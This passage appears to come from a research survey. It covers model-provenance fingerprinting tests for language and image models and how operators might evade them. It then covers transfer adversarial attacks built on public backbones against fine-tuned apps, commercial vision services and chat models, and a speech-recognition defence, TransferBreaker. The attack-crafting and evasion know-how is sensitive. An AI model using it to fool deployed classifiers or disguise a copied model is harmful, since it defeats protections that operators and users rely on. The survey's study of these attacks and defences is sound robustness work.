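In one illustration, the source was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Its instruction-tuned version gave the same answer on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10, as expected from guessing among four options. On 40 ordinary questions, the instruction-tuned version matched the source on 32 and the unrelated model on 21, so most of the test's power comes from choosing the questions well.

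Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models of 1.7 to 14 billion weights, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.967). With the threshold set to allow false matches in 1% of unrelated pairs, about seven of the 672, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs. It did slightly better in a second test, where the researchers varied the suspect models' instructions, settings and supporting documents, as a real service would.

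To use Stemma, the tester needs only text from the suspect model, but needs the source model's scores for every option, which the owner has. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator has not changed the model or the service to evade the test. An operator who knew that the questions came from a public exam collection could train the model to answer such questions differently.

In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues present ZeroPrint, a method first released in October 2025. They argue that the way a model's answer changes when its input changes holds more information about the weights than the answer itself. Their proof covers a single artificial neuron, Y = f(WX + K), and relies on an approximation, so it motivates the claim for a whole language model but does not guarantee it.

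The test sends the model two code-completion prompts and four variants of each, with some words replaced by similar ones. It repeats every prompt 20 times to average out randomness, for a total of 200 queries. Software then converts the prompts and answers into lists of numbers, and a linear fit estimates how changes in the prompts affect the answers. The resulting table of numbers is the model's fingerprint, and the score is its correlation with the source model's fingerprint.

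On a benchmark of 149 model versions built from seven base models, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 and found 36.6% of related pairs at a 1% false-match rate. That was the best result among the methods Shao and colleagues compared that use only a model's answers, but REEF, which reads the models' internal values, found 63.4%. In Stemma's experiments, ZeroPrint found only 19.4%, partly because the source model often received plain text while the suspect model received text in a chat format, which hurt every method that compares wording.

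Shao and colleagues tested evasion by having another model rephrase the prompts before they reached the suspect model, or by adding noise to the suspect's outputs. The fingerprint kept a similarity of 0.865 to 0.913 with the original. They tested only two models, and they measured the fingerprint's similarity but not how often the test was still correct.

### When shared training data looks like ancestry

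In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a more basic problem with inferring a model's ancestry from its behaviour. They gave 32 open models 250 short openings, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens. To compare two models, they divided the number of tokens their lists shared by the number of distinct tokens across both, then averaged the result over all the openings. Two lists with ten tokens in common would score 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

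Models with no documented relationship had an average similarity score of 0.22, while fine-tuned models scored 0.39 when compared with their base. Models from the Pythia research family scored higher still, at 0.48, although they share training data but no weights. After correcting for shared vocabulary, the Pythia models still scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned models, at 0.35 against 0.33. Models that other organisations had trained on the same text also resembled the Pythia models, so the effect was not limited to one laboratory.

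This similarity appears very early in training. Two Pythia models already had a corrected similarity of 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, although they rarely had the correct answer among their top 20. The similarity seems to come from the training text, so two companies that collected similar text could produce similar models without either copying the other.

Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the bases of five models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Among 33 candidates, the true base always ranked in the top two but came first only once. In the other four cases, a close relative ranked first, such as the instruction-tuned version of the same base.

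The main version of TokenPrint uses values from just before the model's last layers, so it needs access to the model itself. A version using only the top five output tokens had an AUC of 0.87 for telling whether two models belonged to the same group, and could work on a service that lists those tokens. Models with weights rounded to 8 bits had a similarity of 0.92 to the original, and those rounded to 4 bits had 0.82 to 0.85. The highest score between two different models was 0.81, so a heavily compressed copy is hard to tell from a closely related model. Wu and colleagues used models with documented histories and did not test any that someone had tried to disguise.

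### Image generators

A text-to-image model poses a similar problem, since fine-tuning can completely change its style. Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, look at the content of its images instead. A prompt such as "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal" leaves the choice of animal open, and models differ in which animals they tend to draw. Fine-tuning data often includes animals but rarely this combination of conditions, so Lee and colleagues expect the original tendencies to survive on such prompts.

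The researchers use 42 such prompts and generate 30 images for each. An image-recognition model sorts the images into categories, such as kinds of animal, and they compare the resulting distribution with those of the candidate base models. Each prompt counts as one vote for the candidate with the closest distribution. The 1,260 images would cost about $50 at a commercial service's prices.

Lee and colleagues traced 13 derived models to their bases, choosing among six candidates that included FLUX and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Some of the 13 had gone through several rounds of merging and preference training. All 13 attributions were correct, and for seven models all 42 prompts pointed to the right base. The least certain attribution was for DreamShaper, a merged model, with 28 of 42 prompts. Their rule accepts an attribution only if the true share of prompts pointing to that base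 is very likely above half, and DreamShaper only just passed.

All 13 suspect generators descended from a model on the list, so the experiment did not test how often the method would wrongly trace a generator with some other origin to a listed model. Prompts also fail when a model cannot follow them. When asked for a savoury baked good in front of a brick wall, some models drew nothing recognisable, although Lee and colleagues can detect and drop such prompts.

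They argue that owners have an advantage over anyone trying to evade the test, because owners can invent new combinations after the suspect model is in use. The test still identified a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 after they tried deleting the concept of animals from it. This is some evidence that the test can withstand crude evasion, but they did not try it on a model trained specifically to change its choices on prompts like these.

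### Long lists and rare matches

Each extra candidate adds a chance of a false match. If a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent, a model unrelated to any of 50 candidates has a 39% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in several existing tests, which falsely matched more unrelated models as the candidate list grew.

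Their alternative considers all the candidates together. They send the same prompts to the suspect and to every candidate, and measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's. To test whether the nearest candidate is significantly nearer than expected if all were equally distant, they repeatedly shuffle the distances among the candidates and count how often chance alone produces one that stands out as much. If this happens less than 5% of the time, they add the nearest candidate to the set of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

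Given enough prompts, the set should contain every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models from a collection of 455, all with at most three billion weights. When two of the 50 listed candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The default test used 100,000 prompts, although the results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000. Even 15,000 is a lot to send to a commercial service unnoticed. The models all had declared parents, so the test did not cover developers who hide a source.

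The set is guaranteed to include any true ancestor. Its protection for an innocent model, however, assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally distant from that model, and in reality they aren't. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that models from the same family can be mistaken for ancestors, and TokenPrint's results suggest that models with the same training data could be too.

Even a good test can produce mostly false matches when true ones are rare. Suppose the owner of an open model looks for its descendants on a hub of three million models, 3,000 of which really are descendants. Suppose also that the test performs as Stemma did, finding 87.8% of related models and wrongly matching 1% of the others. The owner gets 2,634 correct matches and 29,970 false ones, so only about 8% of the matches are correct.

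In general, if a share p of the models are descendants, and the test finds a share t of them and wrongly matches a share f of the rest, then

share of matches that are correct = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

The value of a match therefore depends on how likely the connection was before anyone ran the test:

| Chance of a true connection before the test | Chance after a match |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
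| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

An investigator scanning the whole hub would start at the top of the table, but one who had already seen "kimi" in Cursor's replies would start near the bottom, where a match would be nearly conclusive.

A stricter test, with one false match per 10,000 unrelated models, would leave the owner in the example with about 300 false matches, and 90% of all matches would be correct. But showing that a test is this reliable takes around 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error, because zero errors in n pairs rules out only rates above about 3/n. Zhang and colleagues had 672 unrelated pairs, and Bin Adil and Aamir had 107.

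These calculations also treat every unrelated model as equally likely to cause a false match. In practice, false matches would probably be concentrated among models with similar training data. A second test of the suspect model's answers might then repeat the first test's mistake, but comparing weights would not fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues advise against accusing anyone based on a score alone, and recommend checking it against documentation, licences and development records.

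## How well attacks built on a public vision model carry over to its fine-tuned versions

A picture altered to fool a public model may not fool a product built from it. In tests on phone apps, laboratory models and commercial services, such pictures have carried over anywhere from almost never to almost always. Much of this variation comes from how researchers counted successes and what they compared them with.

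### Why a change made on the source can fool its descendants

If the developer froze the copied layers, F, a small change δ to a picture x shifts the product's features by F(x + δ) − F(x). The attacker can calculate this shift but doesn't know how it will affect the output of the new final layers.

Suppose a classifier with three features scores a picture as f₁ − 2f₂, ignoring f₃, and answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. A photo of a dog has the features 4, 1 and 2, so it scores 2. If an alteration changes the features to 1, 1 and 6, the score becomes −1 and the answer becomes "cat". A second alteration changes only the third feature of the original photo, from 2 to 20. This disturbs the features far more, but the score is still 2 and the answer is still "dog". An attacker who can't see which features the classifier uses therefore has a better chance with a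 change that disturbs many of them.

After light fine-tuning, the features move by F′(x + δ) − F′(x) instead, which should be similar.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares changing a picture's pixels with changing the numbers inside an image classifier partway through its calculation. The pixel changes often fooled other, separately trained classifiers too, but the internal changes hardly ever did. This is probably because separately trained networks detect similar features in a picture but represent them differently. A public model and its fine-tuned version represent features in nearly the same way, so an attack that disturbs the public model's features should also disturb the fine-tuned version's.

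### Counting successful transfers

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measure how often this works with

transfer success rate = altered pictures the deployed model mislabels ÷ all altered pictures

The transfer success rate can be measured over all altered pictures, or only over those the deployed model originally labelled correctly. Suppose an attacker alters 100 pictures using the source model, and the deployed model mislabels 50 of them. The first measure gives 50%. If the deployed model had already mislabelled 20 of those 50 and labelled the other 80 pictures correctly, the alterations caused 30 new errors among 80 pictures, so the second measure gives 37.5%. The first measure would give 20% even if the attacker changed nothing. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede,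 Neto and Sequeira, 2026) uses the second measure.

Either rate also needs a baseline, since some altered pictures fool almost any model. The natural baseline is the same rate for a blind attack, in which the attacker makes the pictures using an unrelated model.

### Ten Android apps

Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on ten of the Android app models they had traced to MobileNet V1 or V2. For each model, they found ten suitable pictures online, such as ten kinds of plant for an app that identifies plants. They altered the pictures with eleven published attack methods, first using the app's source model and then a randomly chosen pretrained model. Two researchers checked the results and counted an attack only if they could not see that the picture had been altered.

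The paper calls the source-based attacks "targeted", meaning only that the attacker knew the source. Most researchers use that word for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label.

| What the app identifies | Weights shared with the source | Success, source-based | Success, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancers | 98% | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Pokémon characters | 97% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Scenes | 81% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
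| Plants | 75% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet categories | 48% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Products | 47% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Flowers | 47% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Actors | 46% | 0.08 | 0 |
| Traffic conditions | 45% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Spoiled fruit | 30% | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Knowing the source model roughly tripled the attack success rate. Attacks built on the source model also worked better on apps that had kept more of its weights, with a correlation of 0.93 between an app's similarity to the source and attack success.

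However, the test used only ten models and ten pictures, so one picture changes a score by 0.1. The researchers report that the source-based attack did at least as well as the blind one in 99% of the 110 combinations of model and method. In their detailed results, it did better in 71, equally well in 38 and worse in one. The combinations are also not independent, because all eleven methods started from the same ten pictures.

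The blind results for the top two apps look odd because the Pokémon app scored 0.2 with all eleven methods and the skin cancer app scored 0.3 with ten of them. This suggests that the apps misclassified the same two or three pictures whichever method was used, and may have done so even before the pictures were altered. Subtracting each app's blind score from its source-based score removes this effect and lowers the correlation with similarity to about 0.76. Similarity still seems to matter, but the gain from knowing the source is the same for the skin cancer app as for the ImageNet one, which shares only half as many weights.

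The attack method also mattered. Three methods that look for a very small change to the picture hardly benefited from knowing the source, with success rates of 0.08 or 0.09 against 0.06 for the blind versions. These methods stop as soon as the picture passes the point where the source changes its answer. The deployed model changes its answer at a slightly different point, so the picture can easily fall short of it.

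### Imitating the developer's own training

In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen tested the 2021 approach under controlled conditions and found it much weaker. They built classifiers from three public models and attacked each classifier with 50 pictures it had labelled correctly. Pictures altered using only the public model fooled the classifiers between 4% and 34% of the time. Huang and Chen attribute this to the difference between the two models' tasks. The attack alters a picture to change the public model's ImageNet label, which may not change the features that, for example, a flower classifier relies on.

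They therefore also imitated the developer's training. Starting from the same source, they trained a small stand-in with only two classes, one of which was the class they wanted the app to get wrong. They retrained roughly the same layers as the developer had, then used the stand-in to alter the pictures. In a second version, the other class was the one the deployed model most often confused with the first.

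| Deployed classifier | Source only | Stand-in | Stand-in with the most confused class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, from MobileNet V2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Flowers, from InceptionV3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Flowers, from ResNet50V2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Everyday objects, from MobileNet V2 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Traffic signs, from MobileNet V2 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The stand-in at least doubled the success rate every time. Small differences in the table mean little, since the same MobileNet V2 flower test gave a source-only score of 0.14 in three experiments and 0.22 in a fourth. Retraining between 10 and 60 of the classifier's copied layers did not protect it, probably because the stand-in had been through the same kind of retraining. The better stand-in succeeded 56% to 66% of the time against the retrained classifiers, compared with 48% when every copied layer was frozen.

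Huang and Chen collected 63,112 apps from Google Play and found 394 with TensorFlow Lite models. They excluded 280 that used only Google's ready-made vision functions. Of the other 114 apps, 53 contained a fine-tuned public model, and the attack worked on 38 of them (71.7%). Some of the 15 failures were apps with no readable list of labels, so the researchers had no class to attack. Others did rare tasks, such as recognising prostate cancer, for which the researchers couldn't find enough pictures to train the stand-in.

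The 71.7% is a share of apps, not of pictures. An app counted once altered pictures for the chosen class could fool it unnoticed, and the researchers don't state how many had to. They give detailed figures for three apps, all built on MobileNet V1:

- The skin cancer app mislabelled 47 of 50 altered pictures of melanoma, although its developer had retrained every layer.
- A traffic sign app missed 38 of 50 altered stop signs.
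- An app that reads out banknotes for blind people misread 28 of 50 altered 500-rupee notes.

For the banknote app, the researchers report a result 143.48% higher than the 2021 attack's. This implies the older attack scored 23%, which is impossible with 50 pictures because it would mean 11.5 of them. The 23% is probably the average from the 2021 survey, so the comparison doesn't show how the older attack would have done on this app.

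These attackers knew much more than which public model the app's model came from. They could read the app's model file, including its weights, and had its list of labels. They needed a stand-in model mainly because the phone format doesn't allow anyone to train the model further or directly calculate how each pixel affects its output. An attacker targeting a model on a company's server would have to guess how many layers the developer had retrained and on what data.

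### Which details of the training matter

Arakelyan and colleagues measured how useful each of these guesses is. They started from 21 public source models, or backbones, covering AlexNet, ResNet and newer transformer designs. All were self-supervised, meaning they were trained without human labels, for example by restoring the colours of grey pictures or putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order.

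The researchers built classifiers from each backbone for four image datasets: two of small everyday pictures (CIFAR-10, with 10 categories, and CIFAR-100, with 100), one of flowers and one of pet breeds. For each dataset, they added either one or three new final layers, then trained either the whole network or only the new layers. This makes 16 classifiers per backbone, or 336 in total, although the paper reports 352.

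Each classifier took a turn as the target. The other classifiers from the same backbone served as surrogates, as if an attacker had built them with partly wrong guesses about the target. The researchers made about 20,000 comparisons between a surrogate's transfer success rate and the success rate of a white-box attack on the target itself.

A wrong guess about whether the developer had retrained every layer or only the new ones reduced the attack's success most. A wrong guess about the dataset had the second-largest effect, and one about the number of new layers had the smallest. This order makes sense because the first choice determines whether the target still contains the public layers unchanged. The order was the same for attacks that sought any wrong label and for those that sought a particular one.

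When the developer had trained only the new layers, attacks built on surrogate models worked nearly as well as the white-box attack. They worked much less well when the developer had retrained every layer, and knowing the dataset or the number of new layers then hardly helped the attacker. Huang and Chen's skin cancer result was different, perhaps because they trained their surrogate specifically to imitate one class of one app.

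Surrogates also did worse on the specialised datasets. Averaged over the 21 backbones, the transfer success rate was 80% for CIFAR-100 and 63% for CIFAR-10, but 47% for pets and 29% for flowers. The CIFAR figures are hard to interpret because the formula also counts pictures that the target mislabelled before any attack. For the five backbones pretrained by restoring colours, the rates were 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100 and 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10, close to the 99% and 90% error rates of random guessing. Either the attacks reduced these classifiers to guessing or the classifiers were poor to begin with, and the formula can't distinguish between the two. Without these five backbones, the averages fall to 74% for CIFAR-100 and 54% for CIFAR-10.

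### An attack that uses only the backbone

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't use the developer's training. It changes each pixel of a picture by no more than a fixed amount, making the direction of the picture's features in the public backbone as different as possible from the original's. In the three-feature example, this corresponds to disturbing many features at once. The attacker needs no labels, training pictures or answers from the product.

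This simple attack beat almost every surrogate and came close to white-box strength, on all four datasets and under both ways of retraining. The bare source may work better than a surrogate fine-tuned for the same task because its weights are closer to the target's. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same source, and each moves the weights by a distance d in a direction unrelated to the other's. Each model is then d away from the source, but the two are about 1.4d apart. A surrogate is therefore a worse copy of the target than the source is, unless it happens to move in the same direction as the target.

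The researchers draw two further conclusions that go beyond their evidence. The first is that knowing the backbone beats a strong black-box attack with a sizeable query budget. They allowed the black-box attack only 10 queries per picture, although they write that such attacks normally need 1,000 to 100,000. The result may hold for a service that strictly limits queries or charges a lot for them, but it doesn't show that an attacker with the backbone does better than one without it who can make many more queries.

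The second conclusion is that having the backbone's weights is as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about how the developer trained the model. The test used pairs of classifiers built on the same ResNet-50 backbone that differed only in how many images the training processed at a time. Attacks built on one classifier did no better against the other than attacks built on the backbone alone, and often did worse. Because both classifiers contained the backbone, this shows only that an attacker who already has it gains little by copying the rest of the developer's training recipe.

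A backbone-only attack may also be easier to notice. It changed the target's scores across all labels more than the white-box attack did, and defenders can look for unusually uncertain scores.

Researchers already design defences against this kind of attacker. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that attackers can download a public model and alter pictures so that they fool any classifier built on it, even after fine-tuning.

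### Shared origin compared with other similarities

Arakelyan and colleagues built every attack on the target model's own backbone, so their study can't show what an attacker loses by starting from the wrong one. Mamede and colleagues tested this on deepfake detectors, which classify a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated pictures.

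They then altered 2,000 manipulated pictures to pass as authentic, using each detector in turn with two attack methods, and tested the results on the other 59 detectors. Only the second method makes pictures that still pass after small rotations, shifts and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when two detectors shared one property and the researchers held the other properties constant.

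| What the two detectors share | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training pictures | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| General type of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

These effects are all statistically significant. The effect of pretraining is the most relevant to source models, because it suggests that fine-tuning doesn't remove the weaknesses a detector inherits. The effect of architecture is consistent with the trace studies, in which a surrogate with the recovered architecture worked better than others.

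Without any matching, a picture made on one detector fooled another only 7.2% of the time on average with the first method and 19.5% with the second. Mamede and colleagues then considered an attacker who has many detectors, none with the target's architecture or its complete training set. When they counted a picture as a success if any of its altered versions worked, the average rate was 64.5%. They describe this as an upper bound, which an attacker could reach only by trying 60 to 80 versions of each picture and seeing the target's answer every time.

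The detectors were only moderately good. When tested on all the kinds of manipulation together, they scored a manipulated picture as more suspicious than an authentic one 75.3% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much of a difference between two detectors is due to chance.

Heavy adaptation can weaken transfer much further. *VEAttack* (2025) reports attacks on the vision parts of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, two systems that answer questions about pictures. The altered pictures rarely disrupted other systems' captions for the same 1,000 photographs. A suggested reason is that the developers had adapted these vision parts so much that their features no longer resembled those of other models. This fits the geometric argument, since these attacks started from one adapted model and aimed at others, but it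 doesn't show how well an attack from the original public model would have transferred.

### Commercial services

All the rates so far come from models that the researchers built or read from a file. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu without knowing which models the services used. They combined different surrogates and attack methods into 180 settings, each with 200 pictures per task.

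Scoring the answers was difficult. One service labelled a photo of a baseball "Sports", "Sphere" and "Baseball", and gave the correct label the lowest score of the three. Mao and colleagues therefore matched each service's labels to their own categories by hand, and ignored low-confidence labels.

In the main object-recognition test, the average misclassification rate was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. The researchers conclude that transfer attacks perform poorly on average, but still advise the services to take them seriously because an inexperienced attacker can make the attack images at almost no cost.

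Mao and colleagues also found that an attack's success depends on much more than how similar the two models are. Surrogates built on a public pretrained model were more accurate than surrogates trained from scratch, but they fooled the services 1.8 percentage points less often. They were slightly better at making the services output a particular wrong label. The researchers infer that similarity between models is extremely hard to define. Their result isn't evidence against source-based attacks, though, because there is no reason to think that their pretrained surrogates shared a source with the services.

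Shared weaknesses don't explain all of the success. Mao and colleagues added random noise to pictures until a surrogate mislabelled them, without calculating which changes would be most harmful. These pictures fooled the services 16.5% to 39.1% of the time, more often than pictures made with many purpose-built attack methods.

More recent methods do much better. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports that three of them fooled Baidu's and Alibaba's services with 74% to 86% of the altered pictures. The services had labelled all the original pictures correctly, but there were only 50, so each rate is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

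*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) covers services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, which on average labelled 60.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly. An attack method published in 2023 reduced this to 22.9%, so it removed at least 62% of the correct answers. If every wrong label counted as a success, the attack's success rate would be 77%, but the rate would be 40% even with no attack.

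Targeted attacks, which try to make a model give a chosen wrong label, have also improved. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the methods of the time could easily cause errors in other models but almost never made them give the chosen label. Attacking several surrogates at once made this happen much more often. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the services gave the surrogate's wrong label for 2.9% to 10% of the pictures.

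*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples for three general-purpose chat models: GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Through their ordinary browser pages, all three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. For a picture of a bird altered to resemble scissors, their descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These single examples show that such errors happen, but not how often.

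None of these attacks relied on knowing which pretrained model the service was built on. Huang and colleagues' blind attacks, made without that knowledge, succeeded only 7% of the time, but they were simple attacks built on a randomly chosen model. If a modern blind attack can fool most commercial classifiers, knowing the pretrained model may improve the success rate by less than the threefold gain Huang and colleagues measured.

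### Whether an attacker can rely on transfer

Success rates matter less if the attacker can't risk failing. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger by measuring what share of altered pictures transfer, when a real attacker needs to know whether one particular picture will work. For example, a person trying to pass an airport's face recognition system undetected would find even an 80% chance of success unacceptable, because it leaves a 20% chance of getting caught.

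To find out whether attackers can predict success, Katzir and Elovici trained 101 networks to read handwritten digits, using the same architecture and training data but different random starting values. They altered pictures to fool one network and tried them on the other 100. On average, a picture fooled 8% of them, and very few pictures fooled nearly all. In a similar experiment with small colour photographs, the average was 36%.

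They then made matching sets of altered photographs on two networks that again differed only in their starting numbers. The two sets gave the same result against the target networks in 80% of cases, but mostly because both failed. Excluding the altered photographs that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%. Test attacks on a surrogate are therefore a poor guide to how attacks will perform on the target, even for an attacker who knows the target's architecture and entire training set.

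The networks in these experiments had no common source and differed because they started from different random weights. A developer who builds on a public model starts from that model's weights instead. Katzir and Elovici say the problem disappears if the attacker knows the target's weights, though they consider this knowledge unrealistic in most cases. But someone who has identified the public model behind a lightly fine-tuned product knows most of those weights.

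Their attack method also made transfer look less likely than it has to be. Like the small-change methods in the Android test, it places each altered picture very close to the point where the surrogate changes its answer, so even a slight difference in the target can make the attack fail.

Their point about the consequences of failure still applies to fine-tuned models. Huang and colleagues' attacks failed 77% of the time even with the right source, and Huang and Chen's better stand-in failed more than half the time on most of its laboratory tests. A person at an airport couldn't rely on either. But someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter may be able to upload many versions and needs only one to get through. Mamede and colleagues' 64.5% comes from a similar situation.

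Failed attempts matter least when the model runs on a phone. An attacker can install the app and test altered pictures on it in private, as Huang and Chen did, and use only the ones that work. The attacker doesn't need to predict whether a picture will transfer, as long as other people's phones run the same version of the model and the altered picture reaches it unchanged.

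## Speech recognition, and whether robustness is inherited too

Developers of speech recognisers also start from public models. OpenAI's Whisper covers 99 languages, and a company that needs better Polish or Arabic can fine-tune it on recordings in that language and keep the result on its own server. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested how well attacks developed on the public model also work on the fine-tuned versions, and designed a defence.

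### Word error rate

An image classifier's answer is a single label, either right or wrong, but a transcript can be partly right. Researchers therefore compare it with a correct transcript and count the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If a recogniser transcribes "the train leaves at nine" as "the train leaves at five today", it gets one word wrong and adds one. The correct transcript has five words, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

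The word error rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors and nothing limits their number. In one of Nafez and colleagues' examples, an attacked model transcribed a three-word Polish phrase as five meaningless fragments. That counts as three wrong words and two extra ones, for a rate of 5 ÷ 3, or 167%.

Whisper goes over 100% for a different reason. It predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so an early mistake can lead to endless repetition or to fluent text unrelated to the recording. It transcribed one attacked recording, of a Portuguese sentence about a late train, as a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching, so someone reading only the transcript would see no sign of an attack.

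### Attacks made on the public model

Nafez and colleagues used four public models: two versions of Whisper, and Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and MMS. They fine-tuned each one separately for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using about 30 hours of volunteers' recordings per language. They then added faint noise to about four hours of test recordings per language. They calculated the most harmful noise from the public model, without querying the fine-tuned one. The noise had about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. The altered recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of intelligibility, although a listener might notice a slight hiss in the pauses.

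This raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Under attack, the rates ranged from 68.4% for a Whisper model for Polish to 110% for a Whisper model for Arabic. The public models averaged 136% under the same attack, so fine-tuning reduced the damage but left most of it.

Noise alone does not explain the result. When the researchers mixed crowd chatter with about sixteen times the energy of the attack noise into Polish recordings, the error rates of three fine-tuned models rose by only 3 to 10 percentage points. However, the researchers did not test an attack made on an unrelated speech model, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage depended on knowing the right source model.

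More fine-tuning hardly improved robustness. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech and tested them along the way. The error rate on unaltered recordings fell steadily, but between 30 and 1,000 hours the error rate under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%.

In the vision results, by contrast, attacks usually lost much of their strength once a developer had retrained every layer. One likely reason for the difference is that the developer of an image classifier changes the task, for example from ImageNet's categories to flowers, while these speech models could already transcribe Polish and only had to get better at it. A model fine-tuned for the same task can keep most of what the source does, including its mistakes. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in language models, where the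 weaknesses of a released model carry over best to models fine-tuned from it.

### Training against the source's weaknesses

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developer looks for the small change δ to a recording x that most increases the current model's error, then trains the model to give the correct transcript y anyway. Nafez and colleagues argue that this protects against more than it needs to, because an attacker who has only the public model can't calculate the worst change for the private fine-tuned model. Their method instead finds the worst change for the public model and trains the fine-tuned model to withstand it.

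The difference is easiest to see for very small changes. Let L be the fine-tuned model's error on the unaltered recording, g a list of how strongly each small change in the recording affects that error, u the direction of change that most harms the source, and ε the size of the change. The two methods then minimise approximately

ordinary adversarial training: L + ε × length of g

training against the source: L + ε × (g · u)

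where g · u is the part of g that lies in the direction u. Suppose a recording could change in only two ways, and the model's sensitivities to them are 3 and 4. The length of g is 5, and ordinary adversarial training tries to reduce both numbers. If the source is vulnerable only to the first kind of change, g · u is 3, and the developer can concentrate on that and leave the model free to use the second.

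TransferBreaker's full training objective is

total = L(f(x), y) + λ₁ L(f(x + δ), y) + λ₂ ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² ÷ d

The term L(f(x), y) is the error of the fine-tuned model f on the unaltered recording, which ordinary fine-tuning also minimises. The next term is the model's error on the altered recording, which counts four times as much as the first because the researchers set λ₁ to 4.

The last term compares internal representations, the numbers that a model computes partway through. Here h(x + δ) is the fine-tuned model's representation of the altered recording, h₀(x) is the source's representation of the unaltered one, and d is how many numbers each contains. The term is the average squared difference between the two, and its weight λ₂ is 2.5. It penalises a model whose representation changes when someone alters the recording.

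Training could instead compare the fine-tuned model's representation of the altered recording with its own representation of the unaltered one. Nafez and colleagues found that this helped less than comparing with the source model. With Whisper in Polish, the error rate under attack was 28.4% with no comparison, 26.6% when the model was compared with itself and 24.2% when it was compared with the source. The source also stays fixed during training. If both sides of the comparison could change freely, training could reduce the difference to zero by giving every recording the same representation.

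Half the time, at random, the developer sets δ to the change that most harms the source model. Otherwise, the developer computes δ using both models, starting with the source and gradually giving more weight to the fine-tuned model. This protects against an attacker who knows about the defence.

### What the defence achieves

Across the 12 combinations of model and language, TransferBreaker reduced the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. On unaltered recordings, its error rate was 18.9%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary adversarial training and 16.4% for undefended models. Without an attack, it therefore gets about one more word in 40 wrong than an undefended model.

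Ordinary adversarial training still performed worse with twice the training time. In Polish, its error rate with Whisper fell only from 44.0% to 41.5%. Cleaning the recordings before transcription was even less effective. A standard noise remover left the error rate with Whisper above 60% in both Polish and Portuguese. A more elaborate purifier lowered it to 50–55%, but roughly doubled the errors on unaltered recordings.

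The defence is much weaker against an attacker who imitates it. Nafez and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows the source and the training method, and builds a stand-in for the private model from other recordings. The table gives average error rates for three of the four models in Polish and Portuguese.

| Training method | No attack | Attack made on the source | Attack made on the stand-in |
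|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13% | 91% | not given |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 17% | 38% | 45% |
| Changes made on the source only | 15% | 23% | 57% |
| The same, with the representation term | 15% | 21% | 56% |
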